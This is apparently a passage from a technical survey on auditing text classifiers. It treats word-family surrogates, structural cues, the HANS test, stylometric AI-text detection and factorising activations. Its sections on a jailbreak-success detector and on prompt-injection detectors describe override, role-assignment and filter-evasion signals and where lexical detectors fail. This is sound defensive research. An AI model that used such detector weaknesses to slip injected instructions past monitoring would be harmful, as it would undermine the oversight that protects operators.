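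None of the 50 features with the largest positive weights refers to harm. Sixteen of them (32%) are phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by", "here are", "you should" and "the following". Features with negative weights include signs of refusal ("can not", "unfortunately") and of academic prose ("therefore", "conclusion", "references"). The highly weighted features also include "url_0", which appears to be left over from preparing the data. Luo and Gowda conclude that the detector classifies style more than safety. They illustrate this with a false alarm in which a model refused a request and then offered a list of helpful resources, introduced by "here are".

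They counted 16 successful jailbreaks of distilgpt2, of which only 3 contained any of the four instructional phrases above. For Gemma, 1 of 4 did. A feature can thus have a large weight even though most members of the class lack it.

The weights are limited evidence about jailbreaks in general, for two reasons. First, the labels came from automatic rules instead of people, and one rule looked for harmful or instruction-like text. If an answer could count as a success because it resembled instructions, the detector may just have learned that rule. Second, the detector was weak. It ranked a random success above a random failure about 70% of the time for distilgpt2 and 67% for Gemma, where guessing gives 50%. With so few successes to learn from, individual weights may depend on a handful of answers.

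Luo and Gowda had to sort 50 features by hand before the instructional style became visible. A factor that collected "start by", "here are" and "you should" would have done this grouping for them and shown its total weight. But most ready-made embeddings cover only single words, and Templeton's has no dimension named after a function word like "here" or "by". An embedding built from general text is also unlikely to include a token such as "url_0", so an audit based on one would drop the clearest artefact in the data before training began. Factorising the audited collection itself, with columns for two-word phrases as well as single tokens, would keep both the instructional phrases and tokens like "url_0".

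### From a coherent dimension to a correct audit

Templeton's study is the only one of the five embedding studies with both intrusion scores and ranked weights, so it is the best place to check whether one supports the other. Three workers on Mechanical Turk judged each item. They found the intruder in 31% of cases for dense vectors, 77% for Faruqui's method and 80% for Word Equations, which rose to 84% when they also saw the dimension's name as a hint. The difference between 77% and 80% is within the margin of error. The hint produced a small but statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.04), although any related word might have had the same effect by giving workers one more example of the group. The gain doesn't establish that the name describes what a classifier uses the dimension for.

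The raters also seem to have judged different vectors from those used for the film-review weights. Templeton computed the published weights with *α* = 0.1, while the paper uses 0.35 unless it says otherwise. The dimensions have the same names in both versions, but the average word has 127 non-zero entries in one and 20 in the other, so the words on a dimension may differ.

Even with identical vectors, an average intrusion score over random dimensions is weak evidence about the few dimensions that an auditor reads. Suppose that raters either see the family of related words or guess among five words. If their accuracy is 80%, they saw the family in 75% of cases and guessed correctly in a fifth of the remaining 25%. If the top-ranked dimensions were like a random sample, about 5 of the top 20 would be unreadable. But there is no reason to expect them to be, because the classifier selects dimensions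 for their use in prediction rather than their clarity. An auditor who wants to rely on an intrusion test should run it on the top-ranked dimensions.

Raters also see very little of each dimension. In the 1,000-dimensional embedding of Murphy and colleagues, the average dimension has non-zero values for 1,818 words, and the test shows five of them. The rest can matter in unexpected ways. "Motorbike" loads mainly on cycling words, but also on a dimension whose top words include "attorney", "malpractice" and "lawyer", presumably because of reports about accidents. A classifier with a large weight on this dimension would respond to motorbikes, and an auditor would report that it relied on legal vocabulary. Word2Sense has a stranger example. The second strongest sense of "bat", after the animal and before cricket, consists of words about cigars and cigarettes, perhaps because BAT is also the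 abbreviation of a tobacco company. Since the vector for "bat" is the same in every sentence, an average of word vectors would add a little tobacco to a text about cricket. Both dimensions would probably pass an intrusion test with ease. (Panigrahi and colleagues offer a way to adjust a word's senses to its context, but they did not use it for text classification.)

The opposite error is also possible, because a shortcut can look incoherent to anyone who doesn't know the collection. If a test item combined newswire words like those in Verma's data ("said", "Monday", "Tuesday" and "factbox") with the intruder "violin", many raters would choose "factbox" or "said". The dimension would then fail the test, although it describes a news agency's style very well. Its words belong together because of who wrote the texts, which raters can't tell from the words' meanings. Researchers who tune an embedding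 for coherence, as Subramanian and colleagues did, may therefore lose some of the word families that an audit needs most.

The instructional phrases in the jailbreak detector show that a coherent family with a large weight can still support a false conclusion. Most readers would recognise the phrases as a group at once, and the detector does respond to them, but it would be wrong to conclude that successful jailbreaks usually contain them. An intrusion test could not have exposed this mistake, because its raters know neither the labels nor the weights, and the dimensions would get the same scores even if every weight of the classifier were zero.

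Templeton acknowledges that there is no way yet to measure interpretability where it matters most, in classifiers built on the embedding. An experiment could show people the ranked families and ask them to predict the classifier's behaviour, such as which of two reviews it will score higher or which edit will change its decision. The experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which crowd workers chose words to delete, came closer to this than any intrusion test, because the researchers could then test the retrained classifiers on new web pages.

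## Cues that lie in order, length and format

The phrases "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have opposite meanings, but each contains "good", "not" and "bad" once. They therefore have identical rows in *X*, the same loadings and the same score. With weights of +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and −0.5 for "not", and a constant of zero, a linear classifier gives both phrases a 38% probability of being positive. No other weights, factors or averaged word vectors would separate them. Someone reading the list of weights would not notice the problem, because the words are relevant and the signs are plausible.

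A structural cue separates the two phrases. Structural cues are evidence in word order, syntax, length, layout or the relation between two texts, rather than in which words occur.

### Where the information disappears

Each step from text to score discards something different.

| Cue | Step that discards it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, punctuation, line breaks, list numbers | Tokenising (splitting the text into units), if it keeps only lower-case words | Words that often accompany the format |
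| Word order, negation scope, who did what to whom | Counting | "Not", "by" and other function words, without their positions |
| Length | Normalising, by rescaling rows or averaging vectors | Very little |
| Markers that occur in few texts | Factorising, which spends a limited number of factors on the larger columns | A bigger family that absorbs the marker |
| Words shared by two texts | Adding up the weighted dimensions | The topics of the two texts |

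Negation shows how a word list can mislead even when the relevant word is on it. "The plot is not dull and the acting is good" and "The plot is dull and the acting is not good" contain the same ten words. An opaque classifier may handle both correctly, but a surrogate trained on word counts can only give "not" a single weight that reflects its average effect. The auditor would then report that the classifier treats "not" as a mild sign of complaint, when it uses "not" to reverse the word that follows.

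Syntax disappears at the same step, as in the earlier example of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

Tasks with two texts have a further limit. If the auditor describes the premise and the hypothesis separately, the linear score is one sum for the premise plus another for the hypothesis, and it can't represent overlap between them. If A and B are unrelated sentences, a classifier that looks for shared words should score the pairs (A, A) and (B, B) above (A, B) and (B, A). But the two matching pairs together use each sentence once as premise and once as hypothesis, and so do the two mismatched pairs. Their total scores must be equal, so the matching pairs can't both score above the mismatched ones, however detailed the description of each text is. To represent overlap, the auditor has to measure it and add it as a dimension. Ravuru and Srivastava point out the same limit in statistics on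 single words, which cannot express a ratio of lengths or a condition on both sentences.

### How length spreads over many factors

When the factors are fitted to raw counts, a text's loadings add up to its number of words, provided that each factor's strengths add up to 1 and the factors fit the counts well. A classifier that uses only length, at 0.01 points per word, can therefore be written as one with a weight of 0.01 on every factor.

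Suppose a classifier's score rises by 0.01 for each word in a text, and text length has a standard deviation of 100 words. If length were a single dimension, its standardised weight would be 0.01 × 100 = 1. Now suppose length is spread across 50 factors, and each loading is a fiftieth of the text's length plus variation in topic, with a total standard deviation of 5 words. Each factor then has a standardised weight of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so any genuine family with a weight of 0.3 would rank above all 50.

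In this example, each of the 50 factors has a correlation of 0.4 with the score, far more than its tiny weight would suggest, and all the correlations have the same sign. This pattern is a reason to add length as a separate dimension. Grouping strongly correlated factors would not reveal the effect of length, because the loadings of two factors have a correlation of only about 0.14. Normalising the rows alone would only hide the effect, because an opaque classifier may still use length when its surrogate no longer can.

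### A word family that stands in for layout

A structural cue is harder to notice when certain words tend to accompany it. Suppose an opaque classifier marks a reply as helpful whenever it contains a numbered list, and 500 of 1,000 replies contain one. The words "first", "next" and "finally" appear in 450 of the replies with lists and 50 of those without. Tokenising has removed the numbers and line breaks, so the surrogate groups these words into one family and gives it a large weight. The surrogate agrees with the classifier on 900 of the 1,000 replies.

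The auditor would report that the classifier favours words that mark sequence, such as "first" and "next". Someone acting on this report might delete those words from a numbered list, but the classifier's output would not change. Joining the items into a paragraph would reverse the output, even if every word stayed the same.

The jailbreak detector that Luo and Gowda trained is a linear model on words and two-word phrases. Its heavily weighted phrases, such as "here are" and "the following", often introduce lists, so they may be traces of layout in the data, but the detector does rely on them. Whether a family is a trace of another cue or the cue itself depends on what the classifier under audit receives as input.

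### Lexical overlap in natural language inference

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, a test for a structural shortcut. They suspected that classifiers predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same for "The actor was paid by the judge".

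The test covers this rule and two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. For each of the three, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any role, so that a classifier could not succeed by judging which event was more plausible.

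Four classifiers were trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 labelled pairs. The table gives their accuracy in percent on MNLI's own test set and on the HANS pairs for the broadest version of the rule. The last column is for classifiers also trained on 30,000 HANS-like pairs.

| Classifier and its input | MNLI | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Overlap, not entailed, after extra training |
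|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA: words without their order, compared across the two sentences | 72 | 99 | 1 | 26 |
| ESIM: words in sequence | 77 | 98 | 1 | 100 |
| SPINN: parse trees | 67 | 96 | 2 | 90 |
| BERT: words in sequence, with earlier training on general text | 84 | 95 | 16 | 100 |

Guessing would give 50% in the HANS columns. All four classifiers nearly always predicted entailment, which their MNLI scores did not reveal. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Crowd workers answered only 76% of the HANS pairs correctly, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so their mistakes don't seem to come from the same rule.

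An audit by word families would miss this shortcut, because BERT was responding to a relation between two texts, which a weighted sum of separate families cannot express. As the last column shows, extra training examples largely corrected the three classifiers whose input includes order or syntax, but DA still failed on most of the pairs because many of them differ only in word order. The corrections were less general than the column suggests. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT scored 97% on the omitted non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases but 0% on the omitted non-entailed passives.

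These four classifiers are now dated, but researchers still use HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava report that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applies the test to a version of Llama-2-7B trained on MNLI.

Word overlap also distorts the embeddings of more recent language models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares each sentence with a paraphrase and with a third sentence that shares most of its words but means something else. A model passes an item if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the third sentence. Two models trained specifically to produce embeddings passed nearly every item in which the third sentence named a different entity. They did much worse when it changed only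 an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who acts on whom. The experiment measures distances between embeddings, so a classifier trained on those embeddings might still learn to separate the sentences.

### Words and structure in prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Detecting one seems to call for structural evidence, because it depends on whether the text claims an authority it doesn't have. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares several kinds of detector on this task.

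Akinrele and Gowda's simplest detector was a logistic regression on tf-idf values for words and two-word phrases. They then added flags for suspicious wording, such as references to system prompts, and finally structural signals for attempts to override instructions, imitate a system message, assign a new role or evade filters. As a stronger comparison, they trained DeBERTa, a neural network, on the full text. Each detector had only 694 training prompts, and they repeated the experiment on three random splits. The table gives the average macro-F1 in percent (the mean of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts).

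| Test prompts | Number | Words and phrases | With flags | With flags and structural signals | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 149 | 60 | 64 | 69 | 93 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 768 | 50 | 56 | 59 | 75 |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 678 | 81 | 62 | 65 | 73 |
| A standard injection benchmark | 3,986 | 67 | 59 | 61 | 64 |

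The structural signals raised the score by 2 to 5 points in every row, but each gain is smaller than the standard deviation over the three splits. The flags had a larger effect, which hurt performance on the last two tests. The detector probably learned from them that words like "ignore" indicate an attack, the mistake that the third test's harmless prompts are meant to trigger.

The comparison is weaker evidence about structure than its labels suggest. Before looking for the structural signals, Akinrele and Gowda convert each prompt to lower case and compress its white space, which removes the line breaks that might set off a fake system message. Most of the signals are matches for fixed phrases, such as "act as" or "step by step", so they are partly lexical traces. A few do more than match phrases. One fires only if an imitation of a system message and a verb such as "ignore" occur within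 140 characters of each other, and another lowers the score of prompts longer than 220 tokens. Akinrele and Gowda don't test these parts separately.

For an auditor, the variation between rows matters more than the average benefit of the signals. The detector that uses only words and phrases is the best of these four on the third and fourth tests and the worst on the other two. A word list that explains a detector's behaviour well on one set of prompts may therefore explain it poorly on another, so the auditor should measure how often a surrogate agrees with the detector on every kind of text the detector will process.

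### Stylometric features

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* by Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) uses a linear classifier with 14 stylometric features (measurements of writing style) and no word list. The features include sentence length, the share of punctuation, the depth of the parse tree and two readability scores. The corpus has 4,998 texts by people, 39,916 generated by eight language models and 273,420 that language models edited from human originals.

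A logistic regression on these features distinguished human from generated text with 91.7% accuracy. For individual language models, accuracy ranged from 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B to 99.1% for Qwen 7B. In two further tests on commercial models, accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini.

The most consistently useful features were lexical diversity, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, and entropy, which is high when a text's words occur about equally often. Both can be calculated from word counts, but a linear score on those counts can't represent them. Suppose three texts have the word counts (2, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The first two have a diversity of 0.5 and the third a diversity of 1. The third text's counts are the average of the other two, so its linear score is the average of their scores and can't exceed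 both. If a detector relies on diversity, a word-based audit would have to attribute the detector's behaviour to particular words.

Length could explain part of the result, because longer texts repeat more words. Shan and colleagues removed the two features that measure length directly, and accuracy fell only to 91.0%. They also split the corpus into quarters by text length and trained a separate classifier on each. Lexical diversity was the most important feature in all four.

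Results on edited text led to the opposite conclusion. The table compares the stylometric classifier with EditLens, a neural detector that takes the text itself as input, by area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Task | Stylometric features | EditLens, Llama version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edited or generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
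| Human or edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Some of the evidence for editing is lexical. Edited texts contained "notably" 27.1 times as often as human texts, "consequently" 20.6 times and "additionally" 6.1 times, but none of the 14 features measures this. A word-family audit would probably find these words quickly. An audit that used only word families or only the 14 features would therefore miss some of the evidence.

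### Shuffling the words

A direct way to test for word order is to shuffle the words of each text, run the original classifier again and count how many predictions change. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, did this with classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT for six two-class tasks. They kept only examples that the classifier had answered correctly, with equal numbers in each class, and shuffled one sentence per example in ten random ways. If *p* percent of the answers remain correct, their sensitivity score is

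(100 − *p*) / (100 − 50),

which is 0 if order makes no difference and 1 if accuracy falls to chance.

When judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the classifiers kept only 50.7% of their answers correct, a sensitivity of 0.99. On the other five tasks, between 75.7% and 89.4% of answers remained correct, including 84.0% for sentiment, a sensitivity of 0.32. The classifiers were almost as confident as before.

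A classifier can pass a shuffle test and still rely on cues that a word list can't explain, because shuffling preserves some structural cues, such as length and the overlap between two texts. The task with the lowest sensitivity to shuffling, 0.21, was deciding whether a passage answers a question. Pham and colleagues found parts of the trained networks that match similar words across the two inputs wherever they occur, a relation that word families can't express. Order may also matter in only a few texts, which barely change the average, so the auditor should look separately at texts that contain a negation.

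A large drop is also hard to interpret because shuffled text is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may be reacting to its strangeness rather than to the loss of a cue it normally uses. On the grammar task, "unacceptable" is the right answer for most shuffled sentences. Less drastic changes make the results easier to interpret. Pham and colleagues also shuffled blocks of three words, which left 90.6% of sentiment answers unchanged, and swapped two nouns, which keeps the sentence grammatical. When judging whether two questions were duplicates, the classifiers kept their original answer for 86.9% of pairs after a swap, although swapping two nouns often changes a question's meaning.

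A similar test measures the effect of line breaks by joining all the lines of a reply into one paragraph while keeping every word in order.

### The gap between the classifier and its surrogate

If a surrogate built on word families often disagrees with the original classifier, possible reasons are structural cues, too few factors, too little training data and effects that depend on combinations of words. Comparing a series of surrogates can help to separate these. Suppose their agreement with the classifier on held-out texts is as follows.

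| Surrogate | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Linear, on 100 word families | 81% |
| Linear, on all the words | 88% |
| Decision trees, on all the words | 90% |
| Linear, on all the words plus line breaks, list markers and length | 97% |

The first step suggests that factorising lost information that accounted for 7 points of agreement between the linear surrogate and the classifier. Adding combinations of words raises agreement by 2 more points, and adding three simple structural dimensions raises it by 9. This would be good evidence that layout or length predicts the classifier's decisions, but it would not yet show that the classifier uses either.

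A small gap can be misleading, since the surrogate in the numbered-list example reached 90% agreement while using the wrong cue. Comparing the accuracy of a simple classifier with that of a complex one is even less reliable, because the difference doesn't measure how much either relies on syntax. On MNLI, BERT was 12 points more accurate than DA, which ignores word order, but SPINN, which receives full parse trees, was 5 points less accurate than DA.

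Adding structural dimensions can also show which word families are traces. In the numbered-list example, the word family and the list marker have a correlation of 0.8. If both are standardised and the classifier's score equals the list marker, a least-squares surrogate that uses only the family gives the family a weight of 0.8. Adding the list marker reduces that weight to 0. An L2 penalty would make this result less clear by splitting the weight between the two. The method also depends on the auditor thinking of the right dimension, and a list marker may itself be a trace of something else, such as length.

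Reading the texts on which the surrogate and the classifier disagree is the best way to find a dimension nobody thought of. In the same example, the two disagree on 100 replies, 50 with a list but no sequence words and 50 with sequence words but no list. An auditor who read twenty of them would probably notice the pattern. A pattern found this way is a hypothesis, which the auditor should check on other texts. If a trace accompanies its cue in every text, only specially written texts like those in HANS can separate the two.

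### Whether n-grams or grammatical dimensions repair the problem

Adding columns for two-word phrases can fix some of the failures that come from counting single words. "Good, not bad" contains "not bad" and "bad, not good" contains "not good", so a classifier can separate them. This helps with negation and fixed expressions, and it is easy to try.

Adding two-word phrases helps only when the relevant words are adjacent. In "not a particularly good film", "not" is three words away from "good", and longer phrases are usually too rare for a classifier to learn from. Factorising can also undo the gain. Every text that contains "not good" also contains "good", and NMF groups columns that occur together, so both may end up in one family with a single weight. Akinrele and Gowda's simplest detector included two-word phrases, but its macro-F1 on harmful requests and ordinary instructions was only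 50%. The change of topic may have contributed as much to this low score as the missing structure.

Phrases do not help with relations between two texts, because the argument about matching pairs applies to any method that describes each text separately. Grammatical dimensions such as those of Word Equations have the same limit. Once averaged over a text, they also show only how often it uses plurals or past tenses, not who did what to whom.

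A classifier given full syntax may still not use it. SPINN's parse trees distinguish subject from object, but before the extra training SPINN was right on only 3% of the pairs in which the hypothesis swaps the two. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes inference models trained on graphs of each sentence's meaning instead of its words. The graphs record who acts on whom, which a word count does not. The researchers suspect that the models learned a new shortcut, predicting entailment when the two graphs share many labels, but they did not test this.

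## Factorising the activations of a trained classifier

The phrases "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same word counts, but a neural network can compute different activations for them because activations can reflect context, such as which word "not" applies to. An auditor with access to the activations can factorise them instead of the counts. The table *A* then has one row for each text and one column for each unit of a layer, and NMF approximates it by *HF*, as before. The classifier under audit computes its decision from these activations, so the auditor doesn't need a surrogate.

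A factor no longer comes with a word list. A row of *F* now gives strengths for numbered units, and a reader can't interpret "0.8 on unit 212", so the auditor has to name each factor from texts that load highly on it.

### COCKATIEL, step by step

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method for image classifiers to text. It divides a trained classifier into two parts. The first turns a text into the activations of a late layer, and the second turns those activations into a prediction.

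The method starts with texts that the classifier puts in one class. Jourdan and colleagues either keep these texts whole or cut them into sentences of at least six words, because they consider one or two words too vague to explain a decision. They run each excerpt through the first part of the classifier and record the activations, which must not be negative. They ensure this in RoBERTa by adding a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the layers that make the final classification. An auditor whose classifier has no suitable layer would have to alter it, and probably retrain it, and would then be auditing a different classifier, although Jourdan and colleagues say the method doesn't require a new model.

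NMF then factorises the activations by minimising the squared error. Since all the excerpts come from one class, the factors describe differences within that class. Most methods factorise one class at a time to avoid confounding the classes, according to *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), which deals with image classifiers. This restriction could hide a shortcut that nearly every text in the class contains, such as the "(Reuters)" tag in Verma's data. A factor that responded to the tag would load on almost all the genuine articles, so an auditor comparing articles with high and low loadings would find the tag in both groups. The auditor could see the contrast by computing the loadings of fake articles on the same factors.

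The next step is to rank the factors by how much they affect the prediction, using a measure called the total Sobol index. Finally, Jourdan and colleagues use occlusion to find the words behind each factor. They replace one word of an excerpt with a blank, compute the activations again and measure how far the loading falls:

*φ* = (loading with the word) − (loading without the word).

Auditors can highlight the words with the largest *φ*. They can also do the same with whole clauses, which gives a coarser but sometimes clearer picture.

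As written in the paper, this step fits each factor to the activations separately, which can produce misleading highlights when factors overlap. Suppose the factors are (2, 1) and (1, 2) and an excerpt has the activations (2, 1). Fitting the factors together gives loadings of 1 and 0, but fitting the second factor alone gives it a loading of (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (1² + 2²) = 0.8. The step could therefore highlight a word for a factor that the joint factorisation doesn't use. Occlusion also has trouble with layout. If a factor responds to numbered lists, blanking any single word leaves the list in place, so the auditor would have to notice the format by reading the excerpts.

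Jourdan and colleagues named the factors by hand. For film reviews, they named the three most important factors for the negative class "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". They acknowledge that another reader might interpret the factors differently.

### Sobol indices and linear weights

To compute the index for one excerpt, Jourdan and colleagues multiply each loading by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask. A mask of 0 removes the factor, and a mask of 1 leaves it unchanged. They rebuild the activations from the masked loadings, pass them through the second part of the classifier and record the output *Y*. The total Sobol index of factor *i* is

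*Tᵢ* = E[Var(*Y* | all masks except *mᵢ*)] / Var(*Y*).

The numerator is the variance of the output as *mᵢ* changes and every other mask stays fixed, averaged over many settings of the other masks. The denominator is the variance of the output when all the masks change. An index of 0 means the factor makes no difference. Because the other masks take many values, the index includes effects that the factor has only in combination with others.

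Linear weights can miss such effects. Suppose that one factor detects negation and another detects words of complaint, such as "dull". A classifier labels a text as a complaint, with an output of 1, when exactly one factor is present, as in "dull" or "not good". It outputs 0 when both are present, as in "not dull", or when neither is. If each factor is present half the time, independently of the other, the average output is 0.5 whether or not a given factor is present, so the best linear model gives both factors a weight of 0. Yet for any fixed value of one factor, changing the other changes the output, so both total Sobol indices are 1.

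The table compares this case with two others, with each mask equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second column gives the weights of the best linear model, and the third gives the change in output when an auditor removes one factor while the other is present.

| Output of the classifier | Linear weights | Change on removing each factor | Total Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × first factor − 1.0 × second factor | 1.5, −1.0 | −1.5, +1.0 | 0.69, 0.31 |
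| 1 if exactly one factor is present | 0, 0 | +1, +1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 if at least one factor is present | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.67 |

In the last row, the two factors are redundant, so removing either one alone has no effect, and a test that deletes one factor at a time would dismiss both. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in networks that process video, where masking a single concept had little effect on the output. They instead masked a large random share of the concepts at once and averaged the results over thousands of samples.

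One disadvantage of Sobol indices is that they have no sign. In the first row, the apology factor raises the refusal score and the instruction factor lowers it, but both have positive indices, so an auditor should also report the direction of each effect. The indices can also add up to more than 1, as in the other two rows, because an interaction counts towards every factor involved.

In the RoBERTa classifiers that Jourdan and colleagues tested, interactions have little room to appear. Only the output layer comes after the ReLU that they added, so the score before conversion to a probability is a linear function of the loadings. Multiplying each factor's unit strengths by the output layer's weights and adding the products gives a weight *βᵢ* for the factor. For an excerpt with loadings *hᵢ*, the total index of this score is then

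*Tᵢ* = (*βᵢhᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*βⱼhⱼ*)².

The index is the factor's squared contribution as a share of the total, so it ranks factors in the same order as their absolute contributions. Converting the score to a probability creates some interaction between factors, because a change in the score moves the probability less when the classifier is already nearly certain. But the index can't show how RoBERTa combines "not" and "dull", because that would have to happen in earlier layers. An auditor would have to factorise one of those layers to detect that interaction.

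Sobol indices can also compare a factor's importance for two labels. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) did this with classifiers that predict a person's occupation from a short biography. They trained a second network to predict gender from the same activations and computed each factor's index for both predictions. They then removed the factors with the highest ratio of importance for gender to importance for occupation, and retrained the occupation classifier. Deleting words from the biographies may not be enough to remove information about gender, since a RoBERTa model could still predict it with over 90% accuracy after explicit indicators such as "he" and "she" were removed. A high index for gender shows only that the second network uses the factor, so an auditor also needs the index for occupation to tell whether the original classifier uses it.

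### How well COCKATIEL's factors match people and the classifier

Jourdan and colleagues used beer reviews to test whether the factors match concepts that people use. They trained RoBERTa to predict whether a review's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. Annotators had marked the passages on appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 further reviews, but RoBERTa never saw these annotations. For each aspect, Jourdan and colleagues picked the factor that best located the marked passages.

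The COCKATIEL paper compares its results with those of networks designed to select the parts of a text that justify a prediction. The table gives scores in percent for COCKATIEL with 20 factors and for the two strongest alternatives. Precision and recall measure how well the text a method selected matches the text annotators had marked.

| Method | Appearance, F1 | Aroma, F1 | Palate, F1 | Taste, F1 | Average precision | Average recall |
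|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCKATIEL | 69.4 | 37.7 | 32.4 | 48.4 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| ConRAT | 55.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 42.4 | 43.8 | 39.7 |
| InvRAT | 49.6 | 26.9 | 24.1 | 34.5 | 37.5 | 31.6 |

COCKATIEL has the highest F1 for every aspect, although its lead on palate is negligible. The advantage comes from recall. For taste, it selected 73.3% of the marked text, against 33.9% for ConRAT, but its precision was lower, at 36.1% against 56.5%. COCKATIEL also left RoBERTa's accuracy at 95.2%, while ConRAT, which makes its own predictions, reached 91.4%.

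Each method had an advantage in this comparison. InvRAT was trained separately on the ratings for each aspect, which COCKATIEL did not use. Jourdan and colleagues chose the best of COCKATIEL's 20 factors for each aspect using the same annotations that they used for scoring, so COCKATIEL's scores are probably somewhat too high. As they point out, the test also does not measure how important the factors are to the classifier. A factor could locate every mention of aroma and have no influence on the predicted mark.

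They tested the factors' influence on a RoBERTa classifier that predicts whether IMDB film reviews are positive. They removed factors one at a time in order of their Sobol indices and recorded the classifier's output. They also ran a test in which they added factors one at a time. In both tests, the output changed faster than in random order and much faster than in reverse Sobol order. They published the results as curves, without summary numbers.

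This is modest evidence that the ranking is faithful to the classifier. The Sobol indices measure how the output responds to masked factors, so a test that also masks factors was likely to favour them. A comparison with a ranking by linear weights would have been a harder test. Neither experiment included a planted shortcut, so they don't show whether an auditor would have found one.

A further experiment used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence. The LSTM had only one important factor per class, which covered positive or negative language in general, whereas RoBERTa had three. Jourdan and colleagues conclude that the LSTM represents the task more simply. But they used 5 factors for the LSTM and 20 for RoBERTa, which may explain part of the difference. Both networks are typical of classifiers from 2023 or earlier, and the results may not carry over to larger language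 models.

Even a correct ranking applies only to the activations that the factors can rebuild. Suppose one unit ranges from 0 to 10 but has an output weight of 0, while another ranges from 0 to 0.5 and has an output weight of 20. Losing the second unit can change a text's score by 10 points but adds at most 0.25 to its squared error, so keeping that unit does little to reduce the error that NMF minimises. *FACE* (2025) changes the objective so that predictions from the rebuilt activations also have to match the classifier's original predictions. An auditor who uses ordinary NMF should pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the classifier and report how often the prediction stays the same.

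### Activations with negative values

A product of two non-negative tables can't contain a negative number, so the closest NMF can get to a negative activation is zero. Many transformers, the networks behind current language models, use an activation function called GELU, which allows small negative values. Ecco, a tool for inspecting language models, sets these to zero before running NMF. This loses little if the values are small, such as −0.1. But many newer models multiply the activations by a second set of numbers, which can produce large negative values, such as −3, and these would also be set to zero.

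Semi-NMF keeps the loadings non-negative but allows the factors to have negative entries. For example, with the factors (2, −1) and (1, 3), a text with a loading of 1 on each has the activations (3, 2). A text contains either some amount of a factor or none, which is easier to interpret than a negative amount. However, factors can cancel each other, as −1 and 3 partly do in the second unit. The word embedding of Murphy and colleagues also combines non-negative loadings with factors that can have negative entries.

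Relaxing the constraint also makes the factors less certain. Ordinary NMF rules out solutions with a negative entry in either table, whereas semi-NMF rules out only those with negative loadings, so more solutions can fit the activations equally well. Additional requirements, such as sparse factors, therefore matter more.

Convex NMF accepts negative activations too, but it requires each factor to be a weighted average of the data. Kowal and colleagues write it as

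*T* ≈ *TGC*,

where *T* is the data table, *G* and *C* have no negative entries, and each column of *TG* is a weighted average of the columns of *T*. If each column of *T* contains the activations of one text, every factor is an average of real texts. For two texts with the activations (2, −1) and (4, −3), equal weights give the factor (3, −2). This could make factors easier to name, because the auditor can read the texts with the largest weights. The restriction may also increase the error, since semi-NMF can choose factors that no average of texts would produce.

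### Semi-NMF inside language models

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. These models generate text rather than classify it, so the experiments tested the factorisation but not its use in auditing a classifier. The experiments also tested whether changing a factor changes the model's behaviour.

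Each layer of these models contains a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the model's representation of a token. Shafran and colleagues recorded these activations for many tokens and factorised them into 100 to 400 factors. After each update, they kept only the entries with the largest absolute values in each factor and set the rest to zero, so each factor is a small group of neurons that tend to be active together. Summing these neurons' vectors, weighted by their entries in the factor, gives the direction in which the group moves the model's representation.

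The loadings show which tokens activate each factor, and the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each factor from its strongest examples. One factor responded to forms of the word "resonate", another to passages about historical documents. To check the descriptions, the researchers generated five sentences that fitted each one and five neutral sentences. More than 75% of the factors were more similar to the activations from the matching sentences than to those from the neutral ones. This is a fairly lenient test, because a wrong description would pass about half the time by chance, and a minority of descriptions still failed it.

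The main comparison was with sparse autoencoders. On this test of descriptions, semi-NMF did about as well as or better than large public autoencoders, and better than autoencoders trained on the same data with the same number of features.

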